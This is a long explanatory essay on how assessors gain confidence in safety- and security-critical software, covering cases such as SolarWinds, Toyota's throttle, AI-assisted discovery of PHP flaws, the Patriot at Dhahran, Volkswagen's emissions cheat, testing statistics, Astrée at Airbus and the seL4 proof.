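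A reviewer could have read all the source code that SolarWinds' developers kept without finding the backdoor, because the intruders had not put it there. Checking the update's signature would not have revealed the backdoor either, because SolarWinds had signed the file. The backdoor went unnoticed until December 2020, when analysts at the security company FireEye, who were investigating a theft from their own network, took the signed update apart and found the malicious code.

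Rebuilding Orion on a clean, separate system and comparing the two executables might have revealed the difference much earlier. The comparison works well only if the same source code always produces exactly the same executable. Many build systems insert the date or a file's location into the executable, so two untampered copies can also differ, and someone has to work out which differences are harmless.

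### A week for more than a year's work

A mission owner wanted several linked commercial applications cleared in under a week and asked to have them "scanned", as if the job were a virus check. The applications were going onto internet-connected machines, and the project was ready to use them immediately. Ghormley and colleagues estimated that the work would take more than a year, at least fifty times as long as the deadline allowed.

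Hiring fifty times as many analysts would not have solved this, even if that many had been available. The applications were connected, so the analysts would have had to spend much of their time sharing their findings. In a week, a team could perhaps have answered one narrow question, such as which outside systems a single application contacts, and listed what it had not examined.

Ghormley and colleagues consider human reverse engineering the best technique available for understanding what software might do, since analysts can answer questions that automated tools cannot. But there are too few analysts, and much modern software is already too complicated for a person to hold in mind. Analysts also have no standard process, so two of them may collect different evidence about the same program, or even reach different answers. For an important question, it therefore seems worth paying two analysts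 to work separately and compare their findings.

Research on how to do this work better is at an early stage. *Software Understanding for National Security (SUNS) Technical Research, Development, and Engineering Roadmap* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2024) lists the study of manual reverse engineering among the research the government needs. The computing society ACM held its first workshop on software understanding and reverse engineering in October 2025 (Basque and Bajaj, 2025, *SURE '25*).

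### Toyota's throttle

NASA's engineers and the experts in the later lawsuits came away with very different opinions of Toyota's throttle software.

In 2010 the US road safety regulator brought in NASA to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's engineers ran automated analysis tools on the source code for the 2005 Camry, modelled parts of the software mathematically, tested the hardware and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation. They found no electronic cause, but warned in their 2011 report that this did not prove there wasn't one. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, left out that warning when he announced the results: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended, high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The regulator blamed sticking accelerator pedals, floor mats that trapped the pedal, and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal.

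Michael Barr, an embedded-software specialist working for people suing Toyota, led a team that had access to the code for about eighteen months. In October 2013 he testified in Oklahoma about the 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, which had killed a passenger. He said a single task calculated the throttle position and ran many of the checks that should have caught a throttle fault. If corrupted memory stopped that task, he said, the throttle could stay open and the mechanism for detecting stopped tasks might not react.

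The teams had started from different information. Barr testified that NASA believed the car's main memory had hardware that corrects single corrupted bits, but the 2005 Camry had no such protection. Toyota had estimated that the software used at most 41 percent of its stack, the memory that holds functions' temporary values. Barr put the figure at 94 percent, not counting functions that call themselves. If a stack overflows, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Anyone who believed both the error correction claim and Toyota's estimate would reasonably have thought memory corruption unlikely.

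NASA and Barr were also answering different questions. NASA wanted to explain the complaints, so it looked for a realistic fault whose effects matched the drivers' accounts. Barr asked what the software could do once something had corrupted its memory. The software could have had the weakness he described even if every driver who complained had pressed the wrong pedal.

One side in a lawsuit paid for Barr's evidence, and his full report is confidential, so other engineers can't check most of it. A corrupted bit leaves no trace, and nobody could show that one had caused the Oklahoma crash. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, but the verdict is weak evidence of what happened in the car. Still, an assessor deciding whether to approve the throttle would need to know what the software could do, and Barr's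 account is more useful than NASA's for that. Checking early on whether the memory chip really corrected errors would also have been worthwhile.

### How well AI reads code

The best controlled test of AI at finding flaws is probably DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in source code without human help. DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software, and the seven finalists' systems together found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37 percent of the planted flaws.

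Because the organisers knew where they had put the flaws, they could also count the misses. None of the seven systems found the other 16. Auditors can't ordinarily count what they missed, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.

Published tests on decompilation and large codebases have dated quickly. LLM4Decompile, a family of language models that Hanzhuo Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns machine instructions back into C. A later version produced code that passed the tests in about 65 percent of attempts, but the test set contained 164 short functions, and code can pass a few tests and still be wrong. *LongCodeBench* (2025), by Stefano Rando and colleagues, tested models on answering questions about real software projects and repairing bugs. The score of one model, Qwen2.5, fell from 70.2 to 40 percent as the amount of code grew. That model came out in 2024,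 so the result is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026, but it does suggest that an assessor should test a model on code of the same size and kind as the system being assessed.

The PHP flaws are a more recent and more consequential example. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the flaws had been in the code for decades.

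Quarkslab's auditors spent two months on PHP in 2024. They reviewed code by hand and also ran it, but the budget limited them to the most critical components, as the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains. PHP Architect (2025) reported that automated scanning alone produced thousands of possible problems, which experts had to sort. The auditors found several vulnerabilities but rated the code's general security as good, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.

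While fixing one of the problems from that audit, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of what became one of the two critical flaws. The developers suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a concrete way to do so. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, and work stalled repeatedly over months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a structural failure, caused by how the security team made decisions and by its lack of resources.

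The security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later it reported that an outsider could take control through this flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. A person had already noticed one of the flaws, so Sabin's statement that AI had uncovered flaws "humans missed for decades" is not quite right. The people working with AI showed how dangerous that flaw was, which finally made the repair urgent.

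OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can find flaws this important before criminals do. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif was more restrained. The firm said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. It added that no model could yet find all bugs from simple prompts.

AI has also given PHP's maintainers more to read. According to the PHP Foundation, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October 2026, and had to check over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something nobody could reproduce. The maintainers use AI to help check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision.

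### Does finding many faults amount to understanding?

Researchers can answer some questions about a program by demonstrating an exploit. Wiz's researchers said that exploiting the PHP flaws took an exceptionally complex chain of steps. Anyone who can demonstrate such a chain has learned a good deal about how the program's memory changes from one step to the next. Under Sandia's definition, they have also fully answered the mission question "Can an outsider take control of this server?"

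The question becomes much harder once the maintainers have repaired the flaw and want to show that the answer is now no. Volker Dusch, who works on security at the PHP Foundation, explained in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) that the same faulty pattern could appear in many places, and that missing even one would have meant another release. Calif found the first example in less than two weeks. The maintainers needed until October to make the repairs, though they also had to coordinate with the organisations that distribute PHP.

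A defender of fault-finding could reply that repeated searches give some idea of how many faults remain. Suppose one search finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. The second search found half of the faults that the first one found, so it may have found about half of all the faults, which would make the total around 30. The two searches found 25 different faults between them, which would leave about five.

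That estimate assumes the searches are independent and all faults are equally easy to find. If both searches tend to find the same easy faults, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. This is a concern with AI searches because different teams often use the same models. Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so their agreement about PHP is weaker evidence of a thorough search than if they had used unrelated tools.

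Many mission questions aren't about faults. An AI system could remove every security flaw from the invented aircraft's software without working out which sensor readings affect the choice of landing site. Asking the system to list every instruction that can change the number of people seen, with its address, would be more useful. A person can check the entries on the list, but checking that none are missing requires a method that covers the whole program, such as static analysis.

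## Testing, and how much confidence a number of tests can give

The analyst who disconnected the camera on a test bench had a specific fault in mind, but most testing is less targeted. Engineers run the software many times, look for failures, and treat a long stretch without any as evidence that the system is fit to use. How strong that evidence is depends on how they chose the tests and how rare failures have to be.

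### Kinds of test

A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself. Developers can rerun thousands of unit tests after every change. For the landing function of the invented aircraft, a unit test might supply a site with three people on it and check that the answer is no. This test can't reveal that the camera software stores −1 when the camera fails, because the camera software isn't running. A system test runs the assembled software, often on the real computers with simulated sensors. A field test uses the complete aircraft, with real weather and real operators. Field tests are slow and expensive, and some situations are too dangerous to stage.

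The Pentagon sorts its tests by purpose. Developmental tests provide feedback on the design, and contractors do part of the work, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Before full-rate production, government testers then run operational tests to establish whether the system works in realistic conditions. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do.

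Fuzzing searches for crashes by running a program on generated inputs, often made by randomly changing a few valid ones. Many fuzzers also record which code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and change those further. But if the aircraft selects a site with people on it, the program keeps running normally, and the fuzzer reports nothing unless someone has written a check for that mistake.

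### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of the code that a set of tests has exercised, and there are stricter and looser ways to count it. Suppose the aircraft decides whether to land like this:

```c
if (site_clear && (operator_approves || battery_low)) land();
```

Suppose a drone should land if the site is clear and either the operator approves or the battery is low. One test in which it lands runs every statement, and adding a second in which it doesn't land covers both outcomes of the decision. The battery could be full in both tests, so both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to include the battery condition.

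Modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178C requires at level A, fixes that problem. For each condition in a decision, testers need two tests that differ only in the value of that condition and produce different outcomes for the decision.

| Test | Site clear | Operator approves | Battery low | Aircraft lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
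| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the effect of the site, tests 1 and 3 isolate the operator's approval, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the battery. If the programmer had left out the battery condition, the aircraft would fail to land in test 4. Four tests are enough to isolate all three conditions, which have eight possible combinations. A decision with 20 independent conditions needs at least 21 tests, out of about a million possible combinations.

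Even full coverage of this kind leaves nearly all possible inputs untested. The landing function in the previous section takes two 32-bit numbers, the count of people and the slope. Three tests cover it completely by every measure above: a site with three people, an empty site with a slope of 5 degrees, and an empty site with a slope of 20 degrees. None of them uses −1, the value that makes a broken camera look like an empty field, and about 18 billion billion other combinations also remain untested. Coverage also doesn't reveal checks that the programmer never wrote, or faults that depend on timing. The Therac-25 fault at Tyler appeared only when the operator made a correction within eight seconds.

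Interpolation is unreliable for software, so passing these tests is weak evidence that the software will handle any particular untried input correctly. Testers can still estimate how often it will fail in service if they draw inputs at random, in the proportions that will occur in service, much as a pollster learns about all voters from a random sample. They can do this without knowing which inputs will make it fail.

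### From a run without failures to a failure rate

A control program handles new inputs many times a second. If each input has the same small chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance that *n* inputs cause no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*). If software fails at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*).

The testers want a run so long that software at the limit would rarely survive it. For 95 percent confidence, they set that chance at 5 percent:

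e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *rt* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *t* ≈ 3/*r*

The invented aircraft's limit is one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours, so the testers need about 30 million hours without one. Ten aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that long. If one failure occurs during the test, the testers have to calculate the probability that software failing at the limit rate would have at most one failure. The equation becomes e^(−*rt*)(1 + *rt*) = 0.05, and the requirement rises to about 47 million hours, or 540 years. To meet the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours, the same ten aircraft would have to fly for about 34,000 years without a failure.

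A confidence of 95 percent means that software which fails to meet the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the software has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit.

Some systems, such as an emergency parachute or a reactor's shutdown system, act only when called on. Testers of these systems count trials instead of hours. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is below 1 in 1,000, they need n trials without a failure, where (0.999)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. That takes 2,995 trials, which is often achievable.

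All of these figures rest on assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant. A fault that builds up while the system runs breaks this assumption.
- The trials are independent. Three thousand parachute releases at the same height and speed are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.
- Test conditions match those in service. AECL's engineers typed too slowly to trigger the Therac-25's fault, and no number of F-22 flights on one side of the International Date Line would have revealed what happened when the fighters crossed it.
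- Nobody changes the software. Strictly, a repair creates a new program with no test record.
- Somebody notices every failure.

The calculation also doesn't help against an attacker. Ghormley and colleagues give the example of a 40-bit input, which has over a trillion possible values. If exactly one of them gives access, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the value can get in every time.

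### Ways around the centuries of testing

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies running at once would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce the first failure. They then examined several possible shortcuts.

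One way to estimate reliability is to fix each fault as it appears and, if failures become rarer at a regular pace, extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

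Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures show up first, and the rest can cause them extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

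Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the answer that most versions give. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But engineers can't establish that the failures are independent without enormous tests. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent, even though the system would fail hundreds of times as often as it would if they were. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood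 and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

Testing faster than real time is the most promising shortcut. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They thought this was of little use for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second on computers with no spare capacity.

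Computing has become much cheaper since then. A thousand simulated copies of the invented aircraft, each running at ten times real speed, would complete 30 million hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this kind of progress but argue that the doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides if each result is correct. If the simulator never generates a person lying in long grass, nobody will learn from the 30 million hours how the aircraft responds to one.

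Butler and Finelli see a choice between accepting a less demanding requirement and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, whereas Littlewood and Strigini want to keep using numbers for reliability, even unwelcome ones. They criticised aviation's software standard for, in effect, requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting other evidence because nobody could demonstrate that rate. In 2011 they complained that some people had used their argument to defend this practice. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

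Another answer is to demand less of the software. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, assessors should never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the software-based protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a separate hardwired system had a target of one in 10,000. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support the software's target. If both systems met their targets and failed independently, they would both fail on only one demand in 10 million, but the assumption of independence needs as much scrutiny here as it does for rival versions of a program.

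### Adding what the assessor already knows

The calculations so far use only the test results. An assessor may also have design reviews, formal proofs and years of experience with a similar product. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the tests. The assessor first states how likely various failure rates seem (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini show that, with almost no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. If a developer's last ten systems all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own, which is too low for a flight control system.

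Stronger prior evidence raises these figures, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence rather than from the tests. For simplicity, suppose the invented aircraft's software fails either once in 100 million hours, which is well within the limit, or once in a million, which is ten times too often. Reviews have made the assessor 90 percent confident that the better figure is correct. The fleet then flies 100,000 hours without a catastrophic failure. There would be about a 90 percent chance of this even at the worse rate, so the assessor's confidence should rise only to about 91 percent. If the worse rate had been one failure in 10,000 hours, the same flights would have practically ruled it out. Testing on this scale can therefore expose very unsafe software, but it is a poor way to distinguish adequate software from software that fails ten times too often.

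An assessor can also claim to know more than the reviews justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious approach. The assessor commits to only a few statements, such as being 90 percent sure that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

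The more cautious approach requires many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the two approaches for a claim that software has a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With an ordinary prior that treats every failure chance as equally likely, the claim requires 4,602 faultless demands. When the assessor specifies only how much of that prior falls into each of three ranges, it requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If one demand fails, the total rises to 9,229 with the full prior and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the partly specified one. Salako and Muhammad accept that for ultra-high reliability, the result still depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand.

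Doubts about whether tests are independent can reduce confidence even more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled an assessor who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that successes come in clusters. As faultless tests accumulate, this assessor's most cautious estimate of confidence rises, levels off and eventually falls towards zero. It can fall because thousands of successes may mean that the tests are too easy or that the checking program misses failures, rather than that the software is reliable. Repeating the same tests won't settle which explanation is right.

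In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. That seems a fair reading of the dispute. Tests can supply most of the evidence for a parachute that must work 999 times in 1,000, but flight tests can supply only a little of the evidence that the aircraft meets its limit of one failure in 10 million hours. The assessor has to defend the rest of that claim on other grounds.

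### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports 97 wounded. A Patriot battery stationed there to intercept such missiles did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

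The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would next appear, the computer had to convert that count into seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could hold only 24 bits of it. The auditors' figures match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which makes it too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the total error was about 0.34 seconds.

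The radar used the prediction to set its range gate, the region of sky where it would look for the missile next. As the timing error grew, the gate moved away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target lay outside the gate. The Army had designed the Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and the Patriot project office received the Israeli data on 11 February. The data showed that the gate had shifted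 by 20 percent after eight hours.

Officials knew that the Patriot would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 percent. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, they could easily have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data, but they didn't. They assumed that other users ran the system for less than eight hours at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software got there the next day.

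More testing of the usual kind would not have revealed this failure. If testers had run the Patriot for 10,000 eight-hour sessions, restarting it each time, they would have had 80,000 hours without the failure, enough to support a rate below one failure in about 27,000 hours. Yet any battery left on for a full day would have looked in the wrong place for every Scud. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems that appear only when the system stays on for a long time.

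### Volkswagen's emissions test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately created a difference between testing and use, whereas the one at Dhahran was unintended. In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds, while the steering wheel hardly moves. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and then ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

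Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. Their results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that road emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

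Thousands more standard laboratory tests would also have produced clean results. The road measurements revealed the excess emissions because driving on the road changed the readings that the software used to recognise a test, but they could not show which readings those were. An assessor who suspects something similar can also vary the laboratory test, for instance by turning the steering wheel while the car is on the rollers. If emissions stay low, the assessor has ruled out that trigger, but the software may be using another.

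## Static analysis and formal proof

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, but no realistic number of tests can rule out a trigger that nobody has tried. Static analysis uses software to examine a program without running it, and some kinds cover every possible input. In a formal proof, a computer checks each step of an argument that a model of the program satisfies a stated property. An assessor can sometimes use either method to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent.

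### What no tool can do

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits all such tools. If a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no tool can give the correct yes-or-no answer for every possible program.

No tool can always determine whether a program will ever switch on the microphone. Suppose one could. Take any program that doesn't use the microphone, and add a command at the end that switches it on. The new program switches on the microphone if and only if the original one finishes. The tool would therefore show whether the original program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that for every program.

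The theorem still allows a tool to answer correctly for many programs and report "unknown" for the rest. It also allows people to prove things about a particular program. Strictly, it applies to programs with unlimited memory, but a real computer has so many possible states that its finite memory hardly makes the analysis easier.

When an analyser can't determine whether an error can happen, it must either report the error and risk a false alarm, or leave it out and risk missing a fault. An analyser is sound if it never misses a fault of the kind it looks for. A developer who wants to find some bugs quickly may prefer an unsound tool with few false alarms, but an assessor who has to vouch for a system needs a sound one.

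Sound analysis can create a lot of work. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a program with 100,000 operations that might go wrong. If only 1 percent of them cause false alarms, someone has to investigate 1,000 alarms.

### An interval analysis by hand

One way to cover every input is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a sensor always gives a whole number from 0 to 10:

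```c
int x = read_sensor();   /* 0 to 10 */
int y = x + 5;
int a = 100 / y;
int d = y - x;
int b = 100 / d;
```

Dividing by zero would be an error, so the analyser checks whether either divisor can be zero.

| Line | Range the analyser calculates | Values that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| `x = read_sensor()` | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| `y = x + 5` | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| `a = 100 / y` | 6 to 20 | 6 to 20 |
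| `d = y - x` | −5 to 15 | 5 |
| `b = 100 / d` | Alarm: `d` might be 0 | 20 |

The analyser has established that the first division is safe for every input without trying any of them. The second alarm is false. To find the smallest value of `d`, the analyser subtracts the largest `x` from the smallest `y`, although the two can't occur together. A more precise analyser would also record that `y` is always `x` plus 5, but this takes more computation.

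Loops cause a further loss of precision. If a loop adds 1 to a number on each pass, the number's range of possible values grows every time, and following it could take billions of steps. The analyser therefore uses widening, which replaces the growing range with a much wider one. This is safe because the wider range still includes every value the number can take, but it can cause more false alarms.

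### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this to one conversion between number types. Code from the earlier Ariane 4 calculated a 64-bit value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767.

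Here is a simplified version in C, with invented figures:

```c
double speed  = read_speed();    /* 0 to 1,000 */
double bias   = 50 * speed;      /* 0 to 50,000 */
short  stored = (short) bias;    /* at most 32,767 */
```

An interval analysis raises an alarm on the last line, because 50,000 is too large. If an engineer tells the analyser that the speed never exceeds 600, the upper limit of `bias` falls to 30,000 and the alarm disappears. An assumption like this was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster.

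The rocket's engineers had done much of this analysis themselves. They examined every operation that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification.

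A sound analyser would have flagged the same conversion, but the engineers could have dismissed the alarm for the same mistaken reason. The analyser would have prevented the accident only if somebody had supplied the right range of speeds.

The main and backup units that measured the rocket's movements were identical, so both failed in the same way, the backup a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then shut down and sent diagnostic data. The flight computer treated this data as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The faulty calculation had no use after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it running because Ariane 4 needed it for late holds in the countdown.

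### Astrée at Airbus

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée, a sound analyser for C programs, in 2001. Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. This kind of check would have flagged the one-byte variable in the Therac-25 that returned to zero on every 256th pass.

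In November 2003 Astrée proved, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, that the 132,000-line main flight control program of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. Astrée later analysed the control code of the A380 in 14 hours without a false alarm, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019). Cousot (2007), who helped develop Astrée, wrote that the A380's program had a million lines.

Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe the work it took to reach zero alarms at Airbus on a program of about 200,000 lines, with each run taking six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms. Many came from one routine for which the tool was widening ranges too often, and 327 remained after the tool's developers added a setting to control this. The engineers then told Astrée to treat several cases separately in a heavily used function, which left 11.

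At least one of those 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two input values were large enough and then divided by their sum, but it read the inputs again for the division, and by then both could have fallen to zero. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms. Delmas and Souyris take this as proof that ordinary engineers can use the tool, although its developers had to improve it along the way.

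Airbus's programs also suit the method unusually well. Astrée's developers designed it for control software that repeats a fixed cycle and doesn't request extra memory while running. A project funded by France's research agency ANR developed a version for software whose tasks run concurrently, and tried it on a 1.6-million-line Airbus program. After four years, this version could analyse the whole program but still raised many alarms.

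Proving that a program has no run-time errors also doesn't show that it does what it should. Astrée would raise no alarm about the −1 that makes a broken camera look like an empty landing site, because comparing −1 with 0 is legal in C. Astrée could check a rule that the count of people must never be negative, but an engineer would first have to think of that rule and add it.

### Three other methods

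Symbolic execution follows a program's paths with unknowns in place of actual inputs. Suppose a supplier's radio software contains this line:

```c
if (3 * code + 7 == 1000003) cut_power();
```

Random testing would almost certainly miss the one code that cuts the power. Symbolic execution treats `code` as an unknown and passes the equation to a solver, which finds that 333,332 works. This is a good way to look for hidden triggers, but the number of paths grows very quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row produce more than a billion paths. The tool usually has to stop before following them all, so it can still miss a trigger.

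Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. Suppose the invented aircraft can choose site A or site B, and lands once an operator has approved. The model needs to record only which site the aircraft has chosen, which site the operator approved, if any, and whether it has landed, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The rule is that it must never land at an unapproved site. A model checker soon finds a way to break it:

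1. The operator approves site A.
2. The software switches to site B, but the approval remains in force.
3. The aircraft lands at site B.

Cancelling the approval whenever the site changes fixes the problem. The aircraft can then reach only six of the 12 combinations, and none of those six breaks the rule. But this result applies to the model, and the real code might still fail to cancel the approval. Delmas and Souyris ruled out model checking at Airbus because they had to verify the finished code.

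A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many cases. This loop sends a queue of *n* messages, where *n* is zero or more:

```c
int sent = 0, waiting = n;
while (waiting > 0) {
    waiting = waiting - 1;
    sent = sent + 1;
}
```

The proof that the loop sends all *n* items in the queue starts with the claim that `sent + waiting = n`. This is true at the beginning, when nothing has been sent. Each pass takes 1 from `waiting` and adds 1 to `sent`, so if the claim was true before the pass, it is true afterwards. When the loop ends, `waiting` is zero, so `sent` equals *n*. The argument works for a queue of any length, provided the numbers fit in memory.

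An invariant is a claim that stays true on every pass through a loop. Finding one can be very hard, but checking it is routine. In systems such as Dafny and Verus, a person supplies the invariants and an automatic solver fills in most of the rest of the proof. In Isabelle, Rocq (formerly called Coq) and Lean, people usually guide the proof in much more detail, and a program checks every step.

### The seL4 kernel

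A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel with about 8,500 lines of code. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the C code does only what its specification allows. They later proved that seL4 prevents one program from changing or reading another's data without permission. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extends the proof to the executable for one type of processor, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

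The research group Trustworthy Systems says the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. Gernot Heiser, one of the developers, puts the proof of the code alone at 11 person-years and 165,000 handwritten lines, or nearly 20 lines of proof for each line of code (*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, on his blog microkerneldude, 2025).

An earlier post, *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), put the cost of designing, writing and proving seL4 at less than $400 per line, excluding reusable tools. That was two to three times the cost of a similar kernel without a proof. At $400 per line, the invented aircraft's 800,000 lines would cost $320 million, which is probably too low. Heiser cites research which found that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a specification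 ten times as long would need a proof about a hundred times as long.

### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) avoided most of that cost by proving only the parts that everything else depended on. Its largest test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. The aircraft part of the programme cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

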